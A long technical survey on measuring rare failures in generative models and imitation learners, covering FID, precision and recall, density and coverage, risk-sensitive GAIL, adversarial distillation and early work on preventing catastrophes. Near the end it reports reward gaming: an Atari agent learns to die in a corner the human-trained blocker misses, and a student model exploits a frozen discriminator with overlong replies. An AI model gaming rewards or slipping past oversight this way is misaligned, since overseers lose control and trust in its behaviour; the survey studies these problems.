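FID also can't distinguish an added mode from a dropped one. Swapping the real and generated data doesn't change the FID, so dropping a real cluster of the same weight and position would also give 0.000026. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) showed this with CIFAR-10 photographs in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*. They used five of the ten classes as the reference and compared it with sets of one to ten classes. A set missing one class and a set with one extra class had similar FIDs.

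### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed measuring the two errors separately. In their definition, a generator's distribution Q has precision α at recall β with respect to the real distribution P if both contain a common part μ:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

The remainder ν_P is what the generator misses, and ν_Q is what it adds. Many pairs of α and β satisfy these equations, so the result is a curve. Maximum precision is the probability that P could produce an output drawn from Q, and maximum recall is the probability that Q could produce an item drawn from P.

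If a generator adds a mode of weight *e* that the real data never contain, its greatest precision is 1 − *e* and its greatest recall is 1. If it drops a mode of weight *e*, these values trade places. The pair separates the errors that FID merges, but neither number moves by more than *e*. (In the Gaussian example, strict precision wouldn't move at all, because a normal distribution gives every value at least some tiny probability. An estimate from samples could fall by about 0.0001.)

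These measures are closely related to what a discriminator does. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) proves that precision and recall are linear combinations of the two error rates of an ideal classifier that separates P from Q. At the point on the curve where precision equals recall, both are 1 minus the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any set of outputs. Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, uses a related inequality for an equal mixture of real and generated items:

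total variation distance ≥ 2 × classifier accuracy − 1.

Adding a bad mode of weight 0.0001 to a distribution shifts it by a total variation distance of 0.0001, so no classifier can tell the original and altered distributions apart with more than 50.005 percent accuracy. Tang estimated accuracy from 25,600 samples of each kind, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, more than 40 times the 0.005 points that the bad mode could contribute.

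To estimate precision and recall for images, Sajjadi and colleagues sorted Inception features into 20 clusters and compared how many real and generated images fell into each. An average cluster holds 5 percent of the images, so a very rare mode will usually share its cluster with far more common content. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, replaced the clusters with nearest neighbors:

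1. Around each real image's features, draw a ball that just reaches its kth nearest real neighbor.
2. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls.
3. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of them.

The measurements used k = 3, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and features from VGG-16, another image classifier. They revealed problems that were not apparent from FID. Almost all the faces from one version of StyleGAN were badly distorted, yet its FID was close to that of a version whose faces were good but less varied. The two versions differed clearly in precision. Another generator, BigGAN, had a good FID but very low recall for pictures of lemons and broccoli.

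Li and Malik explain that recall received little attention before GANs because earlier generative models usually learned by maximum likelihood, which maximizes the product of the probabilities a model gives to its training examples. Ignoring even one example makes that product very small, so maximum likelihood, unlike GAN training, practically guaranteed recall. Researchers could therefore compare the earlier models on sample quality alone.

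Nearest-neighbor precision is an average of yes-or-no judgments, one for each generated image. When bad images occur at a rate of *e* = 0.0001, a sample of 50,000 contains about five, and precision falls by 0.0001 if all five land outside the balls. At a rate of one in a million, the sample has a 95 percent chance of containing no bad images.

### Density, coverage and outliers

Nearest-neighbor estimates also have large errors. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) applied them to two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian. Precision and recall should both have been 1, but came out at 0.68 and 0.67. Outliers caused further errors. An isolated real image is far from its neighbors, so its ball is very large, and any generated image inside the ball counts as realistic, even if it looks nothing like a real one.

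Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements that use only the balls around real items. With M generated items,

density = (1/kM) × total, over generated items, of the number of real balls that contain each item

coverage = share of real items whose ball contains at least one generated item.

Density replaces precision and responds to added modes, while coverage replaces recall and responds to dropped modes. If the two distributions are identical, density averages exactly 1, and coverage approaches 1 − 1/2^k in large samples of equal size, or about 0.97 for k = 5.

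A small example shows how outliers affect all four measures. Suppose the real data are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k = 1. The balls around 0, 1 and 2 have a radius of 1, but the ball around 10 has a radius of 8 and stretches from 2 to 18. A generator produces 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 6. The last two resemble nothing in the data. It then produces an even stranger output, 30.

| | Without the 30 | With the 30 |
|---|---|---|
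| Precision | 4/4 = 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Density | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| Coverage | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |

Without the 30, precision is perfect even though half the outputs are bad, because both bad outputs lie inside the ball around 10. Density exceeds its ideal value because 0.5 and 1.5 each fall inside two balls. Adding the 30 raises recall to 1, because its nearest generated neighbor is 6, so its ball has a radius of 24 and contains the real item at 10.

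Outliers also raise recall with real generators. Naeem and colleagues sorted StyleGAN's images into ordinary ones and outliers, which tended to be distorted, and gradually added the outliers to the sample. Recall rose by more than 11 percent for faces and 15 percent for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2 percent. A developer who tracked only recall could mistake a bizarre new kind of output for an improvement in variety.

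Coverage also detected a gradual loss of modes better than recall did. Naeem and colleagues started with a generator that matched ten clusters and slowly shifted its output toward one of them. Coverage fell throughout, but recall hardly changed until that cluster made up 90 percent of the output. Recall measures whether the generator can still produce samples in a region, so a few remaining samples are enough to keep it high.

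Coverage has a similar weakness, because a single generated item is enough to cover a real one. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which coverage stayed at 1 while the variety of the generated data grew substantially. Density was also noticeably biased in samples of 10,000 or fewer.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, found an extreme case of distortion by outliers. On CIFAR-10, RESFLOW, an older model, had the highest density of any generator, 2.47. Four odd real photographs, including a nearly gray picture of a ship and a horse that seemed to have two legs, each had more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images inside their balls. When Salvy and colleagues capped every ball's radius at the median, RESFLOW's density dropped to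 0.00.

Their *Clipped Density* also caps each generated item's contribution at 1. In the small example without the 30, it gives 0.5 before a final rescaling, which is correct because half the outputs are bad. They calibrated this metric and a matching *Clipped Coverage* so that a score of x indicates the same quality as a dataset in which a share x of the samples are good. This makes the scores much easier to interpret, but one bad output in 10,000 can then lower a perfect score only to 0.9999.

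In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics, including both pairs above, through simple tests with known answers. Every metric failed many of the tests. They recommend the precision measure from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues for detecting invented modes, but advise against it when robustness to outliers matters. A rare catastrophic output may well be both an invented mode and an outlier. The invented modes in their tests were also large. According to Salvy and colleagues, the generated data in one test started with the five real clusters and gained up to five new ones. If the clusters were of equal size, the first invented one held a sixth of the samples.

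Newer proposals try to make these scores more informative. *CADMA* (2026) argues that most recall-type metrics measure coverage only geometrically and can therefore give high recall to a generator that covers the data poorly. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) estimates a ratio for each location instead of one overall score. Values near 0 mark regions where the model produces outputs missing from the data, and values near 2 mark regions of the data that the model misses. These ratios could in principle locate a specific bad mode if the sample contains enough examples of it to estimate them.

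### What the features leave out

These metrics usually work on features, so they treat two outputs with the same features as identical. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues preferred VGG-16 features that place less emphasis on exact spatial arrangement, since two images rarely have the same layout. This is sensible for measuring variety, but a pedestrian beside a car and a pedestrian in front of it differ only in arrangement, so their features may be similar. In text, "take 5 milligrams" and "take 500 milligrams" may also have similar features, because they differ only in the number.

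Even when the features record a difference, distance-based metrics can miss it. Räisä and colleagues tested metrics on distributions that differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others, and every metric failed. Salvy and colleagues ran the same test on their clipped metrics, which also failed.

An example with two Gaussians shows why. Each has 1,000 independent dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and one is shifted by five standard deviations in a single dimension. A simple cutoff in that dimension would classify more than 99 percent of samples correctly. But the squared distance between two random points from the same Gaussian averages about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89, and the shift adds only about 25. Nearest neighbors depend on total distance, so the shift has little influence on them. The metrics that came closest to passing used features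 from a neural network trained on the real data, which suggests that better features can help detect some of the differences that total distance obscures.

Features can also make real and generated samples look different in ways that hardly matter. Naeem and colleagues evaluated convincing GAN-generated handwritten digits and got a density of 0.047 with features from a network trained on photographs, but 0.491 with features from a randomly initialized network. For generated recordings of spoken digits, coverage was 0.020 with the trained features and 0.653 with the random ones. A low score may therefore be due more to the features than to the generator.

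### Other meanings of coverage in language models

In theoretical work on language models, *coverage* often means whether a model gives good responses enough probability for later training or search to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a *coverage profile*, which compares a model with a reference distribution over responses y to a prompt x:

Cov_N = probability, over reference responses, that reference(y | x) / model(y | x) ≥ N.

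Lower values are better, despite the name. If the reference gives a response a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 200, so the response counts as uncovered at N = 100 but covered at N = 1,000. N comes from *Best-of-N* sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A good response that the model almost never produces is unlikely to be among the N.

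The coverage profile measures how often the ratio of reference to model probability is very large. Chen and colleagues proved that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. For large N, in their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the profile predicted success better than KL(reference ‖ model) did, and it sometimes got worse while the KL divergence, which is an average, was still improving.

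This kind of coverage barely detects added modes. If a model copies the reference except for a bad mode of weight *e*, the ratio on every reference response is 1/(1 − *e*). For a bad mode of weight one in a million, the ratio is barely above 1, so Cov_N is 0, a perfect score, for any N of at least 2. Even if a third of the model's responses came from the bad mode, the ratio would be only 1.5 and the score would still be perfect.

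The coverage profile also gives little weight to a rare dropped mode. Chen and colleagues consider a response so rare that it is missing from the training data. Maximum likelihood may then give it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but a response with a reference probability of one in a million adds at most 0.000001 to the coverage profile. That is reasonable for predicting average success on a task, but less so if the missing response is an emergency stop. Calculating the profile exactly requires the reference's probabilities, which are usually unknown unless the reference is another model.

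For preference data, coverage concerns whether the responses that trained a reward model include the kinds that the policy will produce. Let C be the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in the data. Then

average error on the policy's responses ≤ C × average error on the data.

If the policy can write a response that the data could never contain, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. Even when C = 1, the guarantee applies only to the average error. An average error of 0.01 points can include an error of 10,000 points on a response that makes up a millionth of the data.

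*Sample coverage* is whether a particular set of outputs includes a given behavior, which differs from both of the meanings above. A test could miss a rare failure by chance even if the base model gave every good answer ample probability and its reward model had excellent preference data.

### Frequency without harm

The table compares each metric's ideal response to adding or dropping a mode of weight 0.0001, ignoring sampling error and outliers. The FID values come from the one-dimensional example.

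| Metric | What it measures | Added mode | Dropped mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Differences in mean and covariance | +0.000026 | +0.000026 |
| Precision | Share of outputs that resemble real data | −0.0001 | No change |
| Recall | Share of real data within the generator's range | No change | −0.0001 |
| Density | How closely real data surround the outputs | −0.0001 | No change |
| Coverage | Share of real items with an output nearby | Almost no change | About −0.0001 |
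| Coverage profile, N ≥ 2 | Share of reference responses that the model makes at least N times rarer | No change | +0.0001 |

As with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, none of these values depends on how much harm an output does. Precision gives every generated item the same weight, while FID gives some outputs more weight than others based on their position in feature space. In the one-dimensional example, a harmless output ten standard deviations from the mean raises FID about 2,000 times as much as an equally rare but dangerous output one standard deviation away.

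One could instead assign each output a harm score and average the scores. If a fatal dose counted as 1,000,000 and every other answer as 0, a rate of one fatal dose per million answers would give an average harm of 1. But someone would have to assign the scores, and a learned critic assigning them could have the same blind spots that the metric is meant to find. The average would also be hard to estimate by ordinary sampling. In a test of 10,000 answers, the measured average would be 0 about 99 percent of the time and 100 nearly all the rest. Some researchers therefore use importance sampling for rare harmful answers.

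## Simulated robots that imitate an expert and their worst runs

Simulated robots allow a more direct test of rare harm than images or text do, because the simulator gives every run a true cost. Researchers can train a robot to imitate an expert without access to that cost, then use the cost to measure the robot's worst runs. Lower costs are better, and a good run usually has a large negative cost.

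### How a discriminator trains an imitator

*Imitation learning* trains a policy on recordings of an expert. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. But one small mistake can put the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) instead lets the robot practice in a simulator while a discriminator scores its behavior.

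Their method, GAIL, scores *state-action pairs*. The state might be the robot's posture and speed, and the action the forces at its joints. The discriminator estimates D, the probability that a pair came from the expert rather than the policy. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its state-action pairs.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
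3. Update the policy to lower its total cost over a run, where each step costs log(1 − D) and later steps count slightly less.

(Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability, so they write the cost as log D.)

The best possible discriminator assigns a cost of −0.69 to a pair that is equally common for the expert and the policy, and −2.4 to a pair that is ten times as common for the expert as for the policy. It assigns 0, the maximum, to any pair that the expert never produces, whether that pair destroys the robot or is harmless.

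A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later steps again counting less. Ho and Ermon proved that, apart from an optional bonus for randomness, GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's. On simulated walking and running tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's average performance. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 17 controls, it fully matched the expert.

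### Similar steps, different runs

Only one policy can produce a given occupancy measure, so an exact match would give the imitator the expert's whole distribution of runs, including the tail. But Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching isn't practical, because the imitator could never produce a state-action pair missing from the recordings. Their largest Humanoid dataset had 240 recordings of about 50 pairs each, or about 12,000 pairs. GAIL aims for a close match instead, so the imitator's tail can still be very different from the expert's.

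Suppose an expert robot stumbles for one step in every 100-step run and recovers at once. An imitator completes 99 runs perfectly, then stumbles through the entire hundredth. Both stumble on 1 percent of their steps, so if each stumbling step carries a penalty of 1, both have an average penalty of 1 per run. But over the worst 1 percent of runs, the average penalty is 1 for the expert and 100 for the imitator. A discriminator could still tell the robots apart because only the expert recovers, but this difference affects only about 2 percent of the steps.

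*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) considers an imitator whose occupancy measure is within a Wasserstein distance δ of the expert's. It proves that, in the worst case, the gap between their CVaRs over the worst fraction α of runs is at least δ/α. That is ten times δ for the worst tenth of runs and a million times δ for the worst millionth. The worst case here is the least favorable combination of policy, environment and cost, so a typical imitator may do much better.

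### Adding the tail to the objective

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found that GAIL imitators often had heavier tails of bad runs than their experts did. They added a CVaR term to the training objective:

GAIL objective + λ × [η + (1/α) × average excess of a run's cost above η]

Here a run's cost is the total that the discriminator assigns to it, and α is 0.1. Training adjusts the policy and the threshold η to lower the objective, and adjusts the discriminator to raise it. The bracket is the CVaR threshold formula, adapted from rewards to costs, so at the best η it equals the average cost of the worst 10 percent of runs. After a coarse search, Santara and colleagues chose a λ between 0.25 and 0.75 for each task.

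They then ran each trained policy 50 times and used the true costs to calculate the average over the worst 10 percent of runs:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (an arm) | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper (one leg) | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker (two legs) | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

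RAIL's worst runs were better than GAIL's on all five tasks and better than the expert's on three. On Walker, even plain GAIL's worst runs were better than the expert's. The experts were themselves trained policies, and some of them occasionally failed badly, so an imitator that matched their worst runs would fail badly too. The Humanoid expert's cost (lower is better) was −9,840 or lower in about 90 percent of its runs, but its worst 10 percent averaged less than half that magnitude.

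### How much 50 runs can establish

The tail average covers only five runs, the worst 10 percent of 50. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, a fall ends the run, so one fall can change this average a lot. If a good Humanoid run costs −10,000 and an early fall costs −1,000, replacing one fall with a good run would improve the average by 1,800 points. The 49-point difference between RAIL and the expert is therefore negligible, and two runs could account for the whole 3,342-point difference between RAIL and GAIL. Santara and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A failure that happens once in 100 runs would have a 60 percent chance of not appearing in 50 runs.

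A bigger problem is that the GAIL baseline's worst runs were far worse than any in GAIL's original tests. Ho and Ermon had trained GAIL on Humanoid with the same number of expert recordings and also tested it on 50 runs. Their average cost was −10,362, with a standard deviation of 61. No value in a set of 50 can lie more than seven standard deviations from the mean, so every run must have cost about −9,900 or less. The worst five runs in the later experiment averaged −1,299. On Hopper, all 50 of the original runs must have been within about 22 points of −3,561, while the later GAIL tail averaged −1,348. Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and didn't observe such poor tails either. They also report that one of the gradient formulas in *RAIL* appears to be wrong.

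The original GAIL results do contain signs of rare failures, though. With 80 expert recordings instead of 240, the Humanoid imitator's average cost was −10,201, with a standard deviation of 1,324. Forty-nine runs with a cost of about −10,390 and one with a cost of about −930 would produce these figures. The imitator's average was still better than the expert's −9,575, so anyone comparing only the averages would have seen an improvement.

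Santara and colleagues say that RAIL preserves GAIL's average performance, but they support this with smoothed training curves and report no final averages. Without those averages, it is hard to know whether RAIL improved the worst runs in particular or just produced a better policy overall. If run costs follow a normal distribution, the worst 10 percent average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so lowering the mean without changing the standard deviation lowers the tail average by the same amount. A general improvement of this kind may explain the result on Reacher, where GAIL's tail was not heavy.

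### Failures that the discriminator's cost hides

RAIL uses the discriminator's cost to rank runs during training and the true cost only for evaluation. So if the discriminator overrates a dangerous run, that run will probably stay out of the high-cost tail.

Even a perfect discriminator can rank runs in the wrong order, because a run's cost is a sum over its steps. For example, if a 1,000-step run has one catastrophic action and D = 0.5 at every other step, the catastrophe adds 0.69 to the total. In a second run, nothing goes wrong, but the robot's gait is slightly unlike the expert's, so D is 0.49 throughout. This adds 0.02 to the cost of each step, or about 20 to the total if all steps count equally. The tail would include the run with the odd gait and leave out the one with the catastrophe. CVaR over runs keeps good runs from diluting bad ones, but good actions can still dilute a bad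 action within the same run.

Walking robots mostly avoid this problem because a fall ends the run. Each remaining step would have added −0.69 to the run's cost, so a fall with 900 steps left raises the total by about 620. If a surgical robot cut a nerve and then finished the operation normally, its cost would not rise in this way.

### Comparing the imitator's tail with the expert's

Lacotte and colleagues object that RAIL compares the imitator's worst runs with the expert's average behavior. They instead aim to minimize the imitator's average cost while keeping its CVaR no higher than the expert's. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL), adds λ times CVaR to the average cost for both the imitator and the expert, and trains on the difference. The discriminator therefore gives extra weight to the worst runs of both.

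They argue that the standard tasks are poor tests of risk because the policy's choices are the only source of randomness. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, they randomly made some pushes in one direction up to eight times as strong or removed them. In Pendulum, they sometimes increased the force on a swinging arm. In Hopper and Walker, they multiplied the cost by a random number that tended to be larger in situations the expert rarely entered. This last change favors discriminators because it builds in a higher cost for unusual behavior.

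Lacotte and colleagues trained each method ten times on 100 expert runs, with a tail of 30 percent. They corrected the RAIL gradient and tested 100 late versions of each policy, with 300 runs per version. The table gives average costs with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Task and measure | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, all runs | −333 | −296 ± 12 | −315 ± 3 | −319 ± 3 |
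| CartPole, worst 30% | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum, all runs | 162 | 907 ± 41 | 1,150 ± 81 | 908 ± 89 |
| Pendulum, worst 30% | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper, all runs | −6,096 | −5,428 ± 191 | −5,638 ± 220 | −5,622 ± 198 |
| Hopper, worst 30% | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker, all runs | −7,651 | −6,542 ± 252 | −6,894 ± 241 | −6,921 ± 230 |
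| Walker, worst 30% | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

These figures include the averages missing from the earlier experiment. RAIL's overall average was at least as good as GAIL's on three tasks but clearly worse on Pendulum. RS-GAIL had the best tail of the three imitators on every task, although its interval overlapped RAIL's on every task except CartPole. Its lead was clearer when Lacotte and colleagues kept only the ten best of each 100 policies, but they picked those by the true cost, which an imitator wouldn't have in practice. No method matched the expert's tail in the full comparison.

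A 30 percent tail is also far from rare, and it multiplies the weight of a bad run by only about 3.3. RS-GAIL still uses the discriminator's cost to decide which runs are worst, so it can miss bad runs for the same reason RAIL does.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) sought a guarantee about particular events instead of average performance. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator (their word for the expert) in control should stay unlikely with the imitator in control. Their imitator has no discriminator, but it needs the demonstrator to remain available to take over.

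It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

1. Keep every model whose probability is at least κ times the combined probability of that model and all likelier ones.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
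3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to let the demonstrator choose.

For example, suppose one plausible model of a driver brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, while another brakes with probability 0.7 and accelerates with probability 0.3. The imitator brakes with probability 0.7, accelerates with probability 0.1, and asks the driver with the remaining probability of 0.2.

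If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator itself chooses an action with at most the demonstrator's probability, *p*. With probability *q*, it defers to the demonstrator, who chooses the action with probability *p*. The action's total probability is therefore at most *p* + *qp*. If *q* is 20 percent, a one-in-a-million action happens at most 1.2 times in a million. This limit holds even if nobody recognizes the action as harmful or scores it.

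These small excesses multiply over a long run, so the overall guarantee depends on how quickly the imitator stops asking. Cohen and colleagues proved that its questions become rarer over time. They also bounded KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), the direction that heavily penalizes added modes. Their main result limits the probability of any bad event over *t* steps to roughly

S / [ln(S / 27*p*)]³, where S = *t*² × number of actions × (24/*w* + 12) / κ³.

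Here *p* is the event's probability under the demonstrator and *w* is the true model's prior probability. The full formula also subtracts a smaller logarithmic term inside the brackets. The bound approaches zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. For a single step with two actions, *w* = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the full formula gives a limit below 100 percent only when *p* is less than about 2 × 10⁻²², so it guarantees nothing about a one-in-a-million event.

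The bound also applies only while the true model stays on the plausible list. The chance that it ever drops off is at most κ/*w*. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires κ to be a millionth of *w*, which makes S enormous because S contains 1/κ³. A designer who doesn't know *w* has no general way to choose κ. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly. The guarantee also requires the environment to respond the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action.

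In a toy example, the imitator did much better than the formula requires. It learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 possible models of the human agent. A client would quit once the recommendations were clearly unlike the agent's. In 20 trials of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, about 4 percent of the steps that called for a recommendation, and no client quit. However, the starting models were chosen to include the true one. The agent could also take as long as necessary to answer, whereas a driver asked for help half a second before a collision could do little.

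### Discriminators that train language models

Language models can also learn from a discriminator that compares them with an expert. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using about 200,000 of its responses but none of its internal probabilities. Their method, generative adversarial distillation, trains the discriminator to minimize

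−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response)).

In this formula, D is a score rather than a probability. This is the reward-model loss, with the teacher's response always treated as the chosen response. Researchers call a discriminator *relativistic* when it scores real items relative to generated ones in this way. In a test with a small student, where a score of 50 means quality equal to a reference answer, this loss gave an average quality score of 48.9, compared with 47.9 for the ordinary real-or-fake loss.

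The student writes eight responses to each prompt and learns from their scores. An algorithm called GRPO first subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This discards most of the information about how bad a response is. If seven responses get the same score and the eighth gets a lower one, the eighth is always about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, whether it scored one point lower or a thousand.

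Updating the discriminator along with the student removed one blind spot. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating it, training remained stable for thousands of steps. But the overlong responses were common, so the updated discriminator had plenty of examples to learn from, whereas it would have almost no examples of a one-in-a-million failure.

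Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, address a related problem. They point out that a failure can vanish from the discriminator's training data once it becomes rare in the student's latest responses, even though the student can still produce it. Their remedy is to draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of older comparisons. They proved that the best possible score for a response is, up to a constant for each prompt,

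log(teacher's probability / probability in the discriminator's student examples).

Suppose the teacher produces a certain failure once in a billion responses, and the student used to produce it in 10 percent of responses but now does so once in a million. If the discriminator trains only on new examples, the failure's score is about −6.9. If the pool still includes the student's old examples, the failure makes up about 5 percent of the student examples, and the score falls to −17.7. The discriminator then still strongly penalizes a mistake that the student has nearly stopped making.

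The pool doesn't help with failures that were always rare. It holds 4,096 comparisons, enough for about 16 updates, so a one-in-a-million failure would have a 0.4 percent chance of being in it at any time. Ma and colleagues found that the pool raised average quality scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance six times without the pool and once with it.

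Neither team measured rare failures. Ye and colleagues reported average scores on 1,332 prompts and how often human judges preferred each model's answers. Ma and colleagues used 1,311 prompts and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so it gives one fixed answer per prompt. A failure that occurs once in a million sampled responses would almost never show up in either test.

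## Early attempts to train away catastrophic failures

The imitators in the previous section learn from whatever they happen to do in training, so a one-in-a-million failure will probably never come up. Other researchers search for such failures and train on the ones they find. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of the problem in which finding the failures is the main difficulty.

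### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An agent acts over many episodes and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each. It should earn about as much as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, and it should never cause a catastrophe.

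The setup includes an *oracle*, a person or process that can recognize a catastrophe from a record of what the agent observed and did. Developers can show the oracle any record during training, including invented ones, but there is no time to consult it during use. Christiano also assumes that some policy can avoid catastrophe in every situation, so a record counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a plausible situation.

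With unlimited access to the oracle, training would be simple:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If the oracle recognizes a catastrophe, add that record to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain, and return to step 1.
3. Put the agent to use once no environment produces a catastrophe.

A competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections. But the number of possible environments is exponentially large, so nobody can search them all for failures. *Adversarial training* approximates this search with an adversary, a person or second model that tries to find situations in which the agent fails. The hope is that if a strong adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano thought this approach had serious problems and would need to be combined with others.

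Suppose an agent fails in one of every million ordinary episodes and needs 100 examples to learn to avoid the failure. Waiting for those examples would take about 100 million episodes and, outside a simulator, would mean 100 real catastrophes. An adversary that finds a failure every 30 attempts would need 3,000 attempts. Searching for failures also helps with the averaging failure, because developers can make the examples they find as large a share of the training data as they like. The search doesn't solve the scoring failure, because someone still has to recognize each catastrophe. Christiano notes that a powerful system's catastrophic action might look harmless to a human judge.

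### A blocker for Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train game-playing agents without a single catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched each agent play an Atari game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one before it took effect, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training. The blocker was a learned critic, because its decisions determined the agent's penalties, but it could also prevent the actions it penalized.

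Nothing in Atari is truly catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

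Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. All three catastrophes were easy to prevent at the last moment, so the human overseer didn't need to be good at the game.

For comparison, other agents were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain from the rest of the game. Catastrophes became much less common but never stopped. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. An agent that avoids an action stops receiving the penalty for it. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the forbidden action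 kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Attempts at the forbidden action fell from 0.012 per game to 0.003 when the researchers switched off further learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices.

In Road Runner, a player can earn more points by dying at the right moment on Level 1 and repeating part of it than by playing the harder Level 2. An early blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths stayed low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent started going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker did not stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained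 it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Dying in that corner earned points, which rewarded the agent for finding it. Testing the blocker only on typical behavior might not have revealed the problem.

Human labor was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per judgment × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a person had to watch the agent for about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe, to see 120 catastrophes. Catastrophes were this frequent only because an untrained agent constantly tries the forbidden action. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, there were about 100,000 observations per catastrophe, and seeing 120 would have taken 110 days. At one catastrophe per million observations, it would take about three years of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues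 suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes, which would reduce the number of observations per catastrophe.

### Learning where an agent is likely to fail

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, built a method for finding rare failures in two simulated tasks. In Driving, an agent steers a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In Humanoid, an agent keeps a body standing from a random starting pose and fails if it falls. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median Humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran another 300,000 random episodes would have had about a 7 percent chance of seeing no falls.

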